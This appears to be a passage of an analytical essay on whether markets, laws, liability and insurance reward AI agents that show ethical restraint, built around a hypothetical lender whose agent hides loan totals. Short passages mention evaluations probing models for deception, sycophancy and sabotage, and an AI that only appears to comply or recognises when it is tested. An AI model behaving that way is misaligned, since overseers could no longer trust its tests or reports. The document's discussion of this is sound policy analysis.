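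A commitment can also discourage people from making demands. An official who knows that a firm's payment agent can't approve a bribe has less reason to hold up the firm's permit. This works only if he believes no manager can override the agent. Fershtman and Judd similarly assume that owners rarely change their managers' contracts. If Alder could secretly change its AI's instructions at any time, neither Birch nor the official would have much reason to act differently.

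### What shoppers pay for a label

Even if customers can see restraint, they may not pay for it. Hainmueller and colleagues tested this with coffee in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. In their first experiment, some stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees, while others used a similar label that showed only the brand name. After four weeks, the stores switched labels. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label, at the same price.

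In the second experiment, every store used a Fair Trade label, but half charged an extra dollar per pound and explained that the money supported fair trade. The two groups of stores again swapped halfway through. Sales of the more expensive coffee stayed about the same when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, as buyers switched to cheap coffees without the label. At those prices, revenue from the cheaper coffee would have fallen by about 24%.

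Surveys had suggested much more generosity. In a 2006 survey cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, more than half of coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more per pound, then about a third of the average price, for Fair Trade coffee. Yet a few years later Fair Trade coffee had only a little over 3% of the American retail market. People may exaggerate in surveys to look good, so a lender that asked borrowers whether they would pay for an ethical agent would probably get overly optimistic answers.

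A 10% increase in customers could still be worth a lot to Alder. In the opening example, Birch earns $40 more per applicant by keeping quiet about totals and loses $10 of it to refunds and fines, so Alder's restraint has to bring in $30 per applicant to match it. Having 10% more applicants would bring in only $20 per existing applicant if Alder earns an average of $200 from each, but $40 if it earns $400. Borrowers may not respond as strongly as coffee drinkers, especially since a difference in interest rates can cost them far more than a dollar.

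### What buyers of AI pay for

Buyers of AI services seem to pay mainly for useful work. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, credits the two companies' commercial success to agents that write code and do other general tasks. Popularity alone had been hard to turn into revenue. Of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, only 50 million were paying consumer subscribers.

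Anthropic's growth among businesses also began with its products. VentureBeat (2026), using data from the expense management company Ramp, reports that under 8% of businesses paid for Anthropic's AI in April 2025, compared with about 32% for OpenAI. Anthropic's early customers were mostly engineers and AI enthusiasts, and it expanded from there. A year later, 34.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic's AI and 32.3% for OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). These figures cover only businesses that use Ramp, which may be unusually quick to adopt new software.

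It can be hard to tell whether a customer chose an AI for its ethics or its reliability. A company may choose Claude because it trusts Anthropic's principles, or because it expects Claude to make fewer coding mistakes. It might call either reason "trust", but only the first would make restraint towards outsiders profitable.

### Claude after the break with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use of Claude and lost its Pentagon contract. Fortune (2026) reports that on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Military contractors, he said, could no longer do business with it. Because few companies have refused a customer's terms so publicly, the episode is a useful test of whether other customers reward restraint.

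At first, many did. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) reports that about four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT that day as the day before, and attributes the increase to OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon.

But Claude was already rising in the App Store rankings before the final break. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) puts it at No. 131 at the end of January, in the top 20 for much of February and sixth a few days before it reached first place. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) attributes a record increase in paid subscriptions to product launches, marketing and the dispute. The dispute was in the news for part of February,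 so the timing alone can't separate these causes.

The uninstalls are better evidence that people cared about the companies' conduct, because ChatGPT didn't suddenly get much worse. But some people may have been protesting against the Trump administration more than against military AI, and others may have wanted to try an app that was getting a lot of attention. A percentage increase also doesn't show how many people left, and deleting an app doesn't necessarily cancel a subscription.

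Claude kept many of its new customers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in June that the number of consumers paying for Claude had increased by about 75% since January, an estimate based on the card transactions of about 28 million Americans. EMARKETER had earlier reported, also from card data, that subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they start from different dates or some of the new subscribers left. Both also include people who subscribed because they thought Claude was a better product, not to reward restraint.

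Against these gains, Anthropic faced large losses among its business customers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about staying, one had paused talks on a $50 million contract, and another had cut a $10 million contract in half. The company's finance chief warned in a filing, quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

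Anthropic was asking the court to block the designation, so it had a reason to emphasize the harm. Its share of Ramp's customers was still growing in April, which suggests that the dispute didn't stop it from winning business. But losing a few contracts with very large firms would barely affect a count of customers. The threat also remained in October, when Anthropic asked the full appeals court to revisit a 2–1 ruling on the designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

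Consumers would have struggled to make up for losses on that scale. A subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year, so replacing $1 billion would take about 4.2 million new subscribers for a full year. Estimates of Claude's consumer users, paying and free, ranged from 18 million to 30 million, according to BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*.

Some of the doubtful business customers may have admired Anthropic's limits but feared losing military contracts of their own. Even if most customers would rather reward restraint, R can therefore be negative when a powerful buyer punishes it and others have to follow that buyer's lead.

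Customers who reward a company for refusing may also respond more to its public stand than to the harm the refusal prevents. Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) suggests that a company can benefit from looking principled, but adds that domestic surveillance by the Pentagon, one of Anthropic's concerns, was already illegal. A constraint that prevents more harm but gets little publicity might not attract any customers.

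### Staff who accept lower pay

Employees can reward restraint by working for less. Frank's *What price the moral high ground?* finds that people in morally satisfying jobs earn less than others, and that men and women who choose such jobs give up the same amount. He also found earlier studies suggesting that moral concerns influence careers, though most of that evidence was indirect or qualitative.

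Suppose Alder has 40 employees who would earn $80,000 each at Birch but accept 5% less to work for an honest lender. This saves Alder $160,000 a year. If AI agents replace 30 of them, the saving falls to $40,000, since an agent costs both lenders the same. Automation therefore weakens this wage advantage at the firms that use AI most. The advantage may remain strong at AI developers, which compete for a small number of researchers who can be selective about where they work.

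### Whether competition pushes developers towards alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, in which one AI model holds realistic conversations with another to try to provoke deception, sycophancy, sabotage, help with misuse and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results. Scores improved substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

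The scores fit his argument but don't show that competition caused the improvement. Developers also learned better training methods, and many of their researchers wanted safer models for reasons unrelated to sales. xAI faced the same competitors but didn't get the same result, so competition evidently wasn't enough on its own. Rinehart leaves open whether alignment can keep up as models become more capable.

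Customers have good reason to want some of what Petri measures. A company that rents an agent doesn't want it to deceive the company, flatter it or sabotage its work, whether the company is Alder or Birch. Developers that compete for Birch's business should therefore fix these problems. But Birch gains nothing if the agent is also candid with borrowers, and may choose another model if it is. Competition for customers can therefore improve intent alignment without improving value alignment.

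In the Grok scandal of January 2026, users had xAI's chatbot make sexualized images of real people without their consent. The users got what they asked for, and the people in the pictures often weren't customers, so they had no business to take elsewhere. Customers could punish xAI only if they objected to what Grok did to strangers, as some people who uninstalled ChatGPT the following month apparently objected to military uses that didn't affect them. Grok's total users or revenue would be a poor measure of such a reaction, because a scandal also brings publicity, and some people may subscribe to a chatbot because it refuses less.

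## Laws that bind every competitor

The people in Grok's pictures couldn't punish xAI by taking their business elsewhere, but a regulator could fine the company on their behalf. Fines lower the net cost of restraint through pF, the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size.

Suppose a practice earns Birch $1 million a year and carries a fine of $5 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting it each year, the expected fine is $500,000, so Birch gains $500,000 a year on average. At 30%, the expected fine is $1.5 million and Birch loses $500,000 a year on average. The practice breaks even at 20%. For a lender with $50 million of capital, $500,000 is 1 percentage point of yearly growth, so restrained lenders would slowly lose market share if the chance of detection were 10% and slowly regain it if the chance were 30%.

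Delay weakens a fine. If Birch pays $5 million five years after the offence and discounts the future at 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to only $3.1 million today. A 30% chance of paying it has an expected cost of about $930,000, less than the practice earns. Mistakes also weaken a fine. If the regulator wrongly fines 10% of honest lenders as well as 30% of dishonest ones, cheating raises Birch's risk of being fined by only 20 percentage points, and the practice just breaks even.

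### Rules that a firm wants but won't follow alone

Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on outsiders. Each developer may then spend less on safety to move faster, although all of them would be better off if none did.

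Alder and Birch could face the same problem. The table gives invented yearly profits for each combination of choices.

| | Birch is candid | Birch misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is candid | $10 million each | Alder $4 million, Birch $13 million |
| Alder misleads | Alder $13 million, Birch $4 million | $8 million each |

Alder earns more by misleading borrowers, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both mislead borrowers and earn $8 million, though both would prefer the $10 million they would earn if neither did.

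Now suppose a law costs a misleading lender $5 million a year on average. Misleading people then earns a lender $8 million if the other lender is candid and $3 million if it isn't, so candour earns more in both cases. If both lenders are candid, each earns $10 million and neither pays a fine. Even a lender that currently misleads people therefore has a selfish reason to ask for this law.

A weak law leaves the lenders worse off than no law. If the expected penalty is only $2 million, both keep misleading borrowers and earn $6 million each. If it is $3.5 million, a lender expects to earn more by being candid only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be candid too. Askell and colleagues list this kind of trust as one of five factors that help companies cooperate. The others are a larger gain when all companies show restraint, a smaller loss for a company that shows restraint alone,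 a smaller gain for one that exploits its rivals' restraint, and a larger loss when no company shows restraint. Fines help mainly by changing the last two.

Companies have no such reason to want a rule if misconduct raises profits for the whole industry. If each lender earned $12 million when both misled borrowers, the law would cost each $2 million, and they would probably lobby against it together.

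Industries sometimes try to solve the problem without a legislature. In the United States, nuclear plant operators set up an organization that inspects plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. According to Askell and colleagues, the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

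### More developers, more speed

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University model this problem in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. They assume that being first is extremely valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

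If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the winner would lose on average by building AGI. Suppose AGI would be worth $60 billion to whoever builds it safely, a catastrophe would cost every company $100 billion, and each outcome has a 50% chance. Building AGI is then worth −$20 billion on average and letting a rival build it is worth −$50 billion, so each company still wants to be first, even though all of them would prefer that nobody built it.

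The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders call for stronger regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that bound every company would relieve them of the pressure to keep pace. In the model, a company can also benefit from a convincing promise to go slowly because its rivals slow down too, but Alder's candour has no such effect on Birch.

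The model doesn't support every restriction. Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of companies. With only a few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, so limiting computing power could increase that risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

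In other models, competition has less consistent effects. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that may release AI too early to gain a lasting lead, or too late because each hopes to learn from the other's release. They are more likely to rush when their systems are likely to share the same flaws. Choi and colleagues think that well-designed liability could align the companies' joint interest with society's, but that direct regulation may still be necessary because governments can do little about the advantages of going first.

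Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies whose systems can advance faster than the safety measures meant to contain them. If the companies are tied, both pause while their systems are only slightly ahead of the safety measures, but both race once their systems are far ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

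In these models, a catastrophe also hurts the companies that cause it. But most of the harm Birch does falls on its borrowers, so lenders have less reason than AI developers to welcome a rule.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A fine deters Birch's managers only if they expect to pay it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law also impose duties directly on AI agents, and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They call this law-following AI. The agents would have no legal rights, and would stay loyal to their principals within the law.

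Suppose a statute requires lenders to state the total cost of a loan. Birch's law-following agent would state it even if no regulator ever read the chat logs, so Birch would gain nothing by wanting to hide it. The regulator would still have to check which agents lenders use. But if 5,000 lenders rent their agents from ten developers, testing those developers' models is much easier than reading 5,000 sets of logs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes settings, especially government, anyone who wants to use an agent should first have to show that it follows the law. They are unsure where else such a requirement would be justified, so it might never apply to lenders.

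Customers probably won't bring this about by themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that researchers once predicted society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but it hasn't.

One objection is that the law is often unclear. Earlier proposals would have translated statutes into computer code, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues rely on current models' ability to read ordinary legal language, but that ability doesn't make a vague law precise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a court would find it misleading to mention only the $127 monthly payment. An agent that refuses anything with more than a 10% chance of being illegal would mention the total, while one with a limit of 50% might not. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to agents taking some legal risk but don't settle how much. Birch would choose the agent with the highest limit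 available.

Laws can also be unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) asks what an agent should do about laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. Letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine equal treatment and eventually the rule of law. One possible answer is for agents to follow international human rights where national law violates them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models already refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. O'Keefe and colleagues limit the danger by focusing on foundational laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, but they acknowledge that the law sometimes makes people do things they consider immoral.

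A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post on the idea, objected that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. But Birch's agent follows Birch's preferences, not those of people in general.

The requirement also has to be enforceable. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI may only appear to comply unless someone keeps checking for violations. A test of the agent, like an audit of instructions, fails if the agent recognizes the test or the lender switches agents afterwards. Law-following AI therefore gives a regulator fewer things to inspect, but p still matters.

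### What the penalties are and who has paid them

The European Union's AI Act has some of the largest penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

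Even a fine of 3% of turnover may be too small to deter a developer by itself. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion saves 1% of it each year by ignoring a safety duty. If the Commission takes four years to impose the maximum fine, the developer saves €400 million and pays €300 million. It would gain €100 million even if it were certain to be caught, so the power to block sales may deter it more than the fine does.

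An EU ban that began on 2 December 2026 addresses conduct like Grok's, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if such images are its system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The system's ability to produce them doesn't by itself break the rule. Terms of service that forbid users to make them probably aren't a sufficient safeguard. The rule therefore puts pressure on the developer where some customers want the misconduct.

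William Fry notes that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI covered by product legislation to 2 August 2028. Systems used to assess people's creditworthiness are in the first group, so for now a careless lender can avoid the expense of meeting these duties.

As of early December 2026, reported enforcement of the AI Act consisted of requests for information, with no fines. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) writes that the Commission sent these requests to more than 30 companies. On the first day of the new ban, the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act.

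Enforcement of that law, which covers online platforms, gives a rough idea of how often European investigations lead to fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has supervised large platforms since April 2023 and has reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation. It has fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. p can't be calculated from these numbers, because many cases are still open and nobody knows how many violations the Commission never investigated. The numbers also leave out companies that change their conduct to avoid a fine. The Commission recently closed one case after Meta promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content.

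Another case against Meta shows how long a sanction can take. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that an investigation opened in 2024 has reached a preliminary finding that Meta did too little about fraudulent advertisements. Meta rejects the finding. It could be fined up to 6% of its yearly revenue, or more than $12 billion, but two years after the investigation began, it has not had to pay any fine over these advertisements.

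American states rely more on disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, which could add up quickly for an agent that quotes thousands of prices a day if courts count each quote separately. The notice may also lead customers to compare prices, making the practice less profitable even without a fine. A California law in effect since January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a price-fixing scheme, but it may not cover agents that separately learn to keep prices high.

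A second California law, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the developer can still rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The fine is also small. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue.

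### When rules protect the firms that ask for them

Companies have publicly supported some of these rules. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for powerful AI models to the US Senate in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's law on safety frameworks before it passed. In the model of the two lenders, supporting such rules is a sensible response to competition. But a company might also want a rule because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators.

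People with either motive can support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle compared such alliances to the one behind bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competitors.

The details of a rule are better evidence of whom it benefits than the speeches in its favour. Suppose every lender must pay for a $2 million audit. The audit costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a lender that takes in $1 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million, so the rule could put a small, honest lender out of business while a large, dishonest one survives. If auditors instead charge in proportion to the number of loans, large lenders gain much less of an advantage. California's revenue threshold similarly makes its law a poor tool for keeping out small developers.

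Less competition can itself make restraint easier, because protected firms earn rents that can fund it. In the Chicago model, the race is also safer with fewer companies. But a rule that keeps newcomers out protects Birch's rents as well as Alder's, and Birch can spend its own on lobbying.

Companies can also weaken a rule after it passes by influencing the regulator. Askell and colleagues note that regulating AI well requires a detailed understanding of the technology, and the companies have much of that knowledge. If lenders persuaded the regulator to leave fees out of the "total cost", Birch could comply by quoting $7,618 instead of $7,868. Alder would again lose business if it mentioned the $250 in fees.

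### Lawful ways to mislead

Even a well-enforced law covers only the conduct it describes. Suppose hiding the total used to add 5 points to Birch's growth. Once the law reliably prevents that, Birch's agent may state the total in the middle of a long message about holiday plans, which may add 2 points. The law has reduced Alder's disadvantage but not removed it, and a law-following agent can still send the message because it is legal.

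Legislators could forbid this trick too, but they usually need years to amend a statute, and Birch can rewrite its agent's instructions in an afternoon. A broad ban on misleading conduct is harder to evade than a list of forbidden tricks. But it is also vaguer, so honest lenders are more likely to be fined by mistake, which reduces the advantage of being honest.

### Leaving a strict country or exporting its rules

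Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate easily, so national regulation might lead countries to compete for them by offering laxer rules. They also cite research in which international cooperation and competition between regulators led to stricter rules instead.

Much depends on whether a law applies where the company is or where its customers are. If only lenders based in a country have to state the total, Birch can move its office abroad and serve the same borrowers. If the law covers every loan to a resident, Birch can avoid it only by giving up those borrowers. The EU's ban on sexual images likewise covers systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

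Large markets can spread strict standards. David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* describes how California's limits on car emissions influenced rules elsewhere. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for American buyers had little to lose from stricter rules in Europe, while their rivals had more to lose. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford explains how EU rules can spread without any other government adopting them. A company that needs its European customers may follow the EU's standard everywhere if making separate versions would be too difficult or expensive.

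Training a separate AI model for each market can be expensive, while changing a model's instructions costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $30 million a year outside Europe from a model without a restriction that European law requires, but training that second model would cost $100 million a year. The developer would sell the restricted model everywhere. If the restriction were only a line in the instructions, the developer would remove it outside Europe and earn the extra $30 million. Software makes such country-by-country differences easy. In January 2026, for example, X announced that it would block Grok from producing revealing images of real people in places where such images were illegal. European law is therefore more likely to change how developers train their models for the whole world than to change what a lender outside Europe tells its agent.

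## Liability and insurance prices

Regulators can fine Birch for harm, and the people it harmed can sue for compensation. In the formula for the net cost of restraint, a lawsuit works like a fine, with p as the chance that the victims win and F as the amount they receive.

Suppose Birch's unconstrained agent gives it a 4% chance each year of losing $2 million in a lawsuit, while Alder's chance is 1%. On average, lawsuits then cost Birch $80,000 a year and Alder $20,000. Birch's managers could easily overlook this, because the loss occurs only about once in 25 years. Insurance replaces the uncertain loss with a yearly bill. An insurer that knows both risks will charge Birch $80,000 and Alder $20,000, plus a loading for its own expenses and profit. The rest of this example leaves out the loading, so Birch pays $60,000 a year more than Alder.

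If misleading borrowers earns Birch an extra $40,000 a year, this difference in premiums makes the practice unprofitable. The difference matters even more where lenders copy whichever rival did better last year. Without insurance, Birch finishes $40,000 ahead of Alder in most years and others copy it, but the higher premium leaves it $20,000 behind.

### When restraint doesn't lower the bill

The insurer may not know which lender is which. If half of its clients are like Birch and half are like Alder, it breaks even by charging everyone $50,000, so Alder saves nothing by showing restraint.

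| Situation | Yearly cost without restraint | Yearly cost with restraint | Saving from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, but enough money to pay $2 million | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurance priced by risk | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurance at one price for everyone | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| No insurance, and only $500,000 to lose | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The last row describes a small loan broker that would go bankrupt after paying $500,000 of the $2 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such a broker may take too little care, and it may also run an agent that does more harm than it earns. If the agent earns $30,000 a year and does $80,000 of harm on average, the broker pays only $20,000 of that and still makes $10,000, while its victims bear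 the other $60,000.

The broker also has little reason to buy insurance. Without a constraint, it would pay $80,000 a year for full cover to avoid an average loss of $20,000. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about average profit buys no cover if it can't pay for the harm it might cause, and that even a cautious firm goes without if it has little enough to lose.

The legal standard can affect whether a firm adopts restraint. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose restraint costs the broker $18,000 a year. Under strict liability, restraint saves the broker only $15,000, so it skips the restraint. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat restraint as proper care, the restrained broker avoids all liability and saves $20,000, so it adopts the restraint. This works only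 if victims can prove that the restraint was missing.

A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they can't. In the table, compulsory cover raises the broker's saving from $15,000 to $60,000 if the price depends on risk, but cuts it to zero if everyone pays the same price.

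A common price also drives away lower-risk clients, which economists call adverse selection. Alder pays $50,000 to cover an average loss of $20,000, so it may cancel its policy. If all the restrained lenders cancel, only those like Birch remain and the premium rises to $80,000. Alder must then go without insurance or pay the premium for an unconstrained agent.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The insurer could read Alder's instructions in January and give it the lower price, and Alder could then delete its ethical constraint in February. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, restores some of the incentive to take care. But with a deductible of $200,000, deleting the constraint costs Alder an extra $6,000 a year on average, far less than the $40,000 it would gain.

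### Who is liable for an AI agent

An insurer can't charge Birch for a harm that no court would make Birch pay for. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Deployers, the firms that put an agent to work, can recover little of their losses from its developer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what the company owes a business customer to the fees of the previous twelve months. Other developers offer similar terms, though several protect customers against intellectual property claims. If Birch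 pays $30,000 a year for its model and loses a $2 million case, it could recover at most 1.5% of the loss. These terms leave the cost with the principal who wrote the instructions, but give the developer less reason to build a model that refuses harmful ones.

Victims can still sue a supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, which supplies screening software to employers. A federal judge let the case continue in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, another federal judge let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot app. Neither ruling decided whether the company had done wrong.

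The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. If a country is late, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

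The directive would do little for Birch's borrowers. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a hidden $250 fee. A product is defective under it if it is less safe than people were entitled to expect, and an agent that does what Birch wants may not meet that test. Borrowers would have to use national consumer or contract law instead. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the new product rules keep the limits that made the old ones largely ineffective.

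Members of the US Congress proposed opposite changes to AI liability in 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems under federal product liability rules, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. California adopted a safety law that year that relies on disclosure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law doesn't focus on liability for harm, unlike the bill the state's governor had vetoed a year earlier.

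### Insurers are leaving AI out of general policies

Most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, cites the broker Aon's estimate that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. CSIS quotes a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". For these policies, Alder and Birch are in the table's third row, where restraint saves no money.

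Insurers are now trying to remove the silent cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for that category, and the third applies to harm from products and completed work, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

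An insurer may file the exclusion without using it. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, and in July an author of the forms told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were using them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose such exclusions.

Some exclusions are very broad. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from the insurer Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Under this wording, Alder could lose its cover for a claim merely because the borrower alleged that an AI was involved. The exclusion applies with or without an ethical constraint, so it discourages using AI rather than misusing it.

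But exclusions also end moral hazard. If Alder and Birch can both pay $2 million, losing their cover moves them from the third row of the table to the first, where restraint saves $60,000. The small broker moves to the last row and saves only $15,000. Exclusions therefore encourage restraint at firms with money to lose, but they leave the small broker's victims without most of their compensation.

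### Specialist cover and what it tests

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. CSIS lists limits of up to $25 million per client at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Munich Re's policy pays when a model fails to meet an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate. Cowbell has announced a policy for small American businesses from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, Cowbell's policy covers agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, as well as some claims by outsiders, such as claims of algorithmic discrimination.

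Much of this insurance covers agents that fail their principals. Birch's agent stays within its authority and performs well by Birch's standards, so insurers could consider it a good risk until borrowers sue.

AIUC's standard has the same limitation. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that certification under the standard, AIUC-1, comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* describes an audit of about 5,000 trials, including attempts to talk the agent out of its restrictions and checks for invented information and leaks of confidential data. An agent that quotes $127 a month and never mentions the $7,868 total might pass all of these, because it hasn't invented or leaked anything. An insurer could add a test with simulated borrowers, but it would have a financial reason to do so only if misled borrowers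 were likely to sue.

Insurers are beginning to ask about constraints. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that they ask whether a client has written down explicit prohibitions for its autonomous systems. It predicts that firms with poor oversight will face restricted cover or much higher premiums. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a similar warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing. These are forecasts, and as of December 2026 no insurer seems to have published how much less it charges for an agent with a given constraint, so there is no known market figure to compare with the $60,000 in the example.

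A reliable discount would require data that insurers don't have. To have the usual 80% chance of telling a 4% yearly risk from a 1% risk, an insurer would need to observe about 425 lenders at each risk level for a year. By then, many would have changed their models or instructions. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers collect little information about how clients use AI.

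Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* suggests that live monitoring could partly replace this missing history. An insurer that receives a log of every change to Alder's instructions would notice if the constraint disappeared in February. According to the article, firms without monitoring may face lower limits, larger deductibles or no cover.

### Cover for deliberate harm

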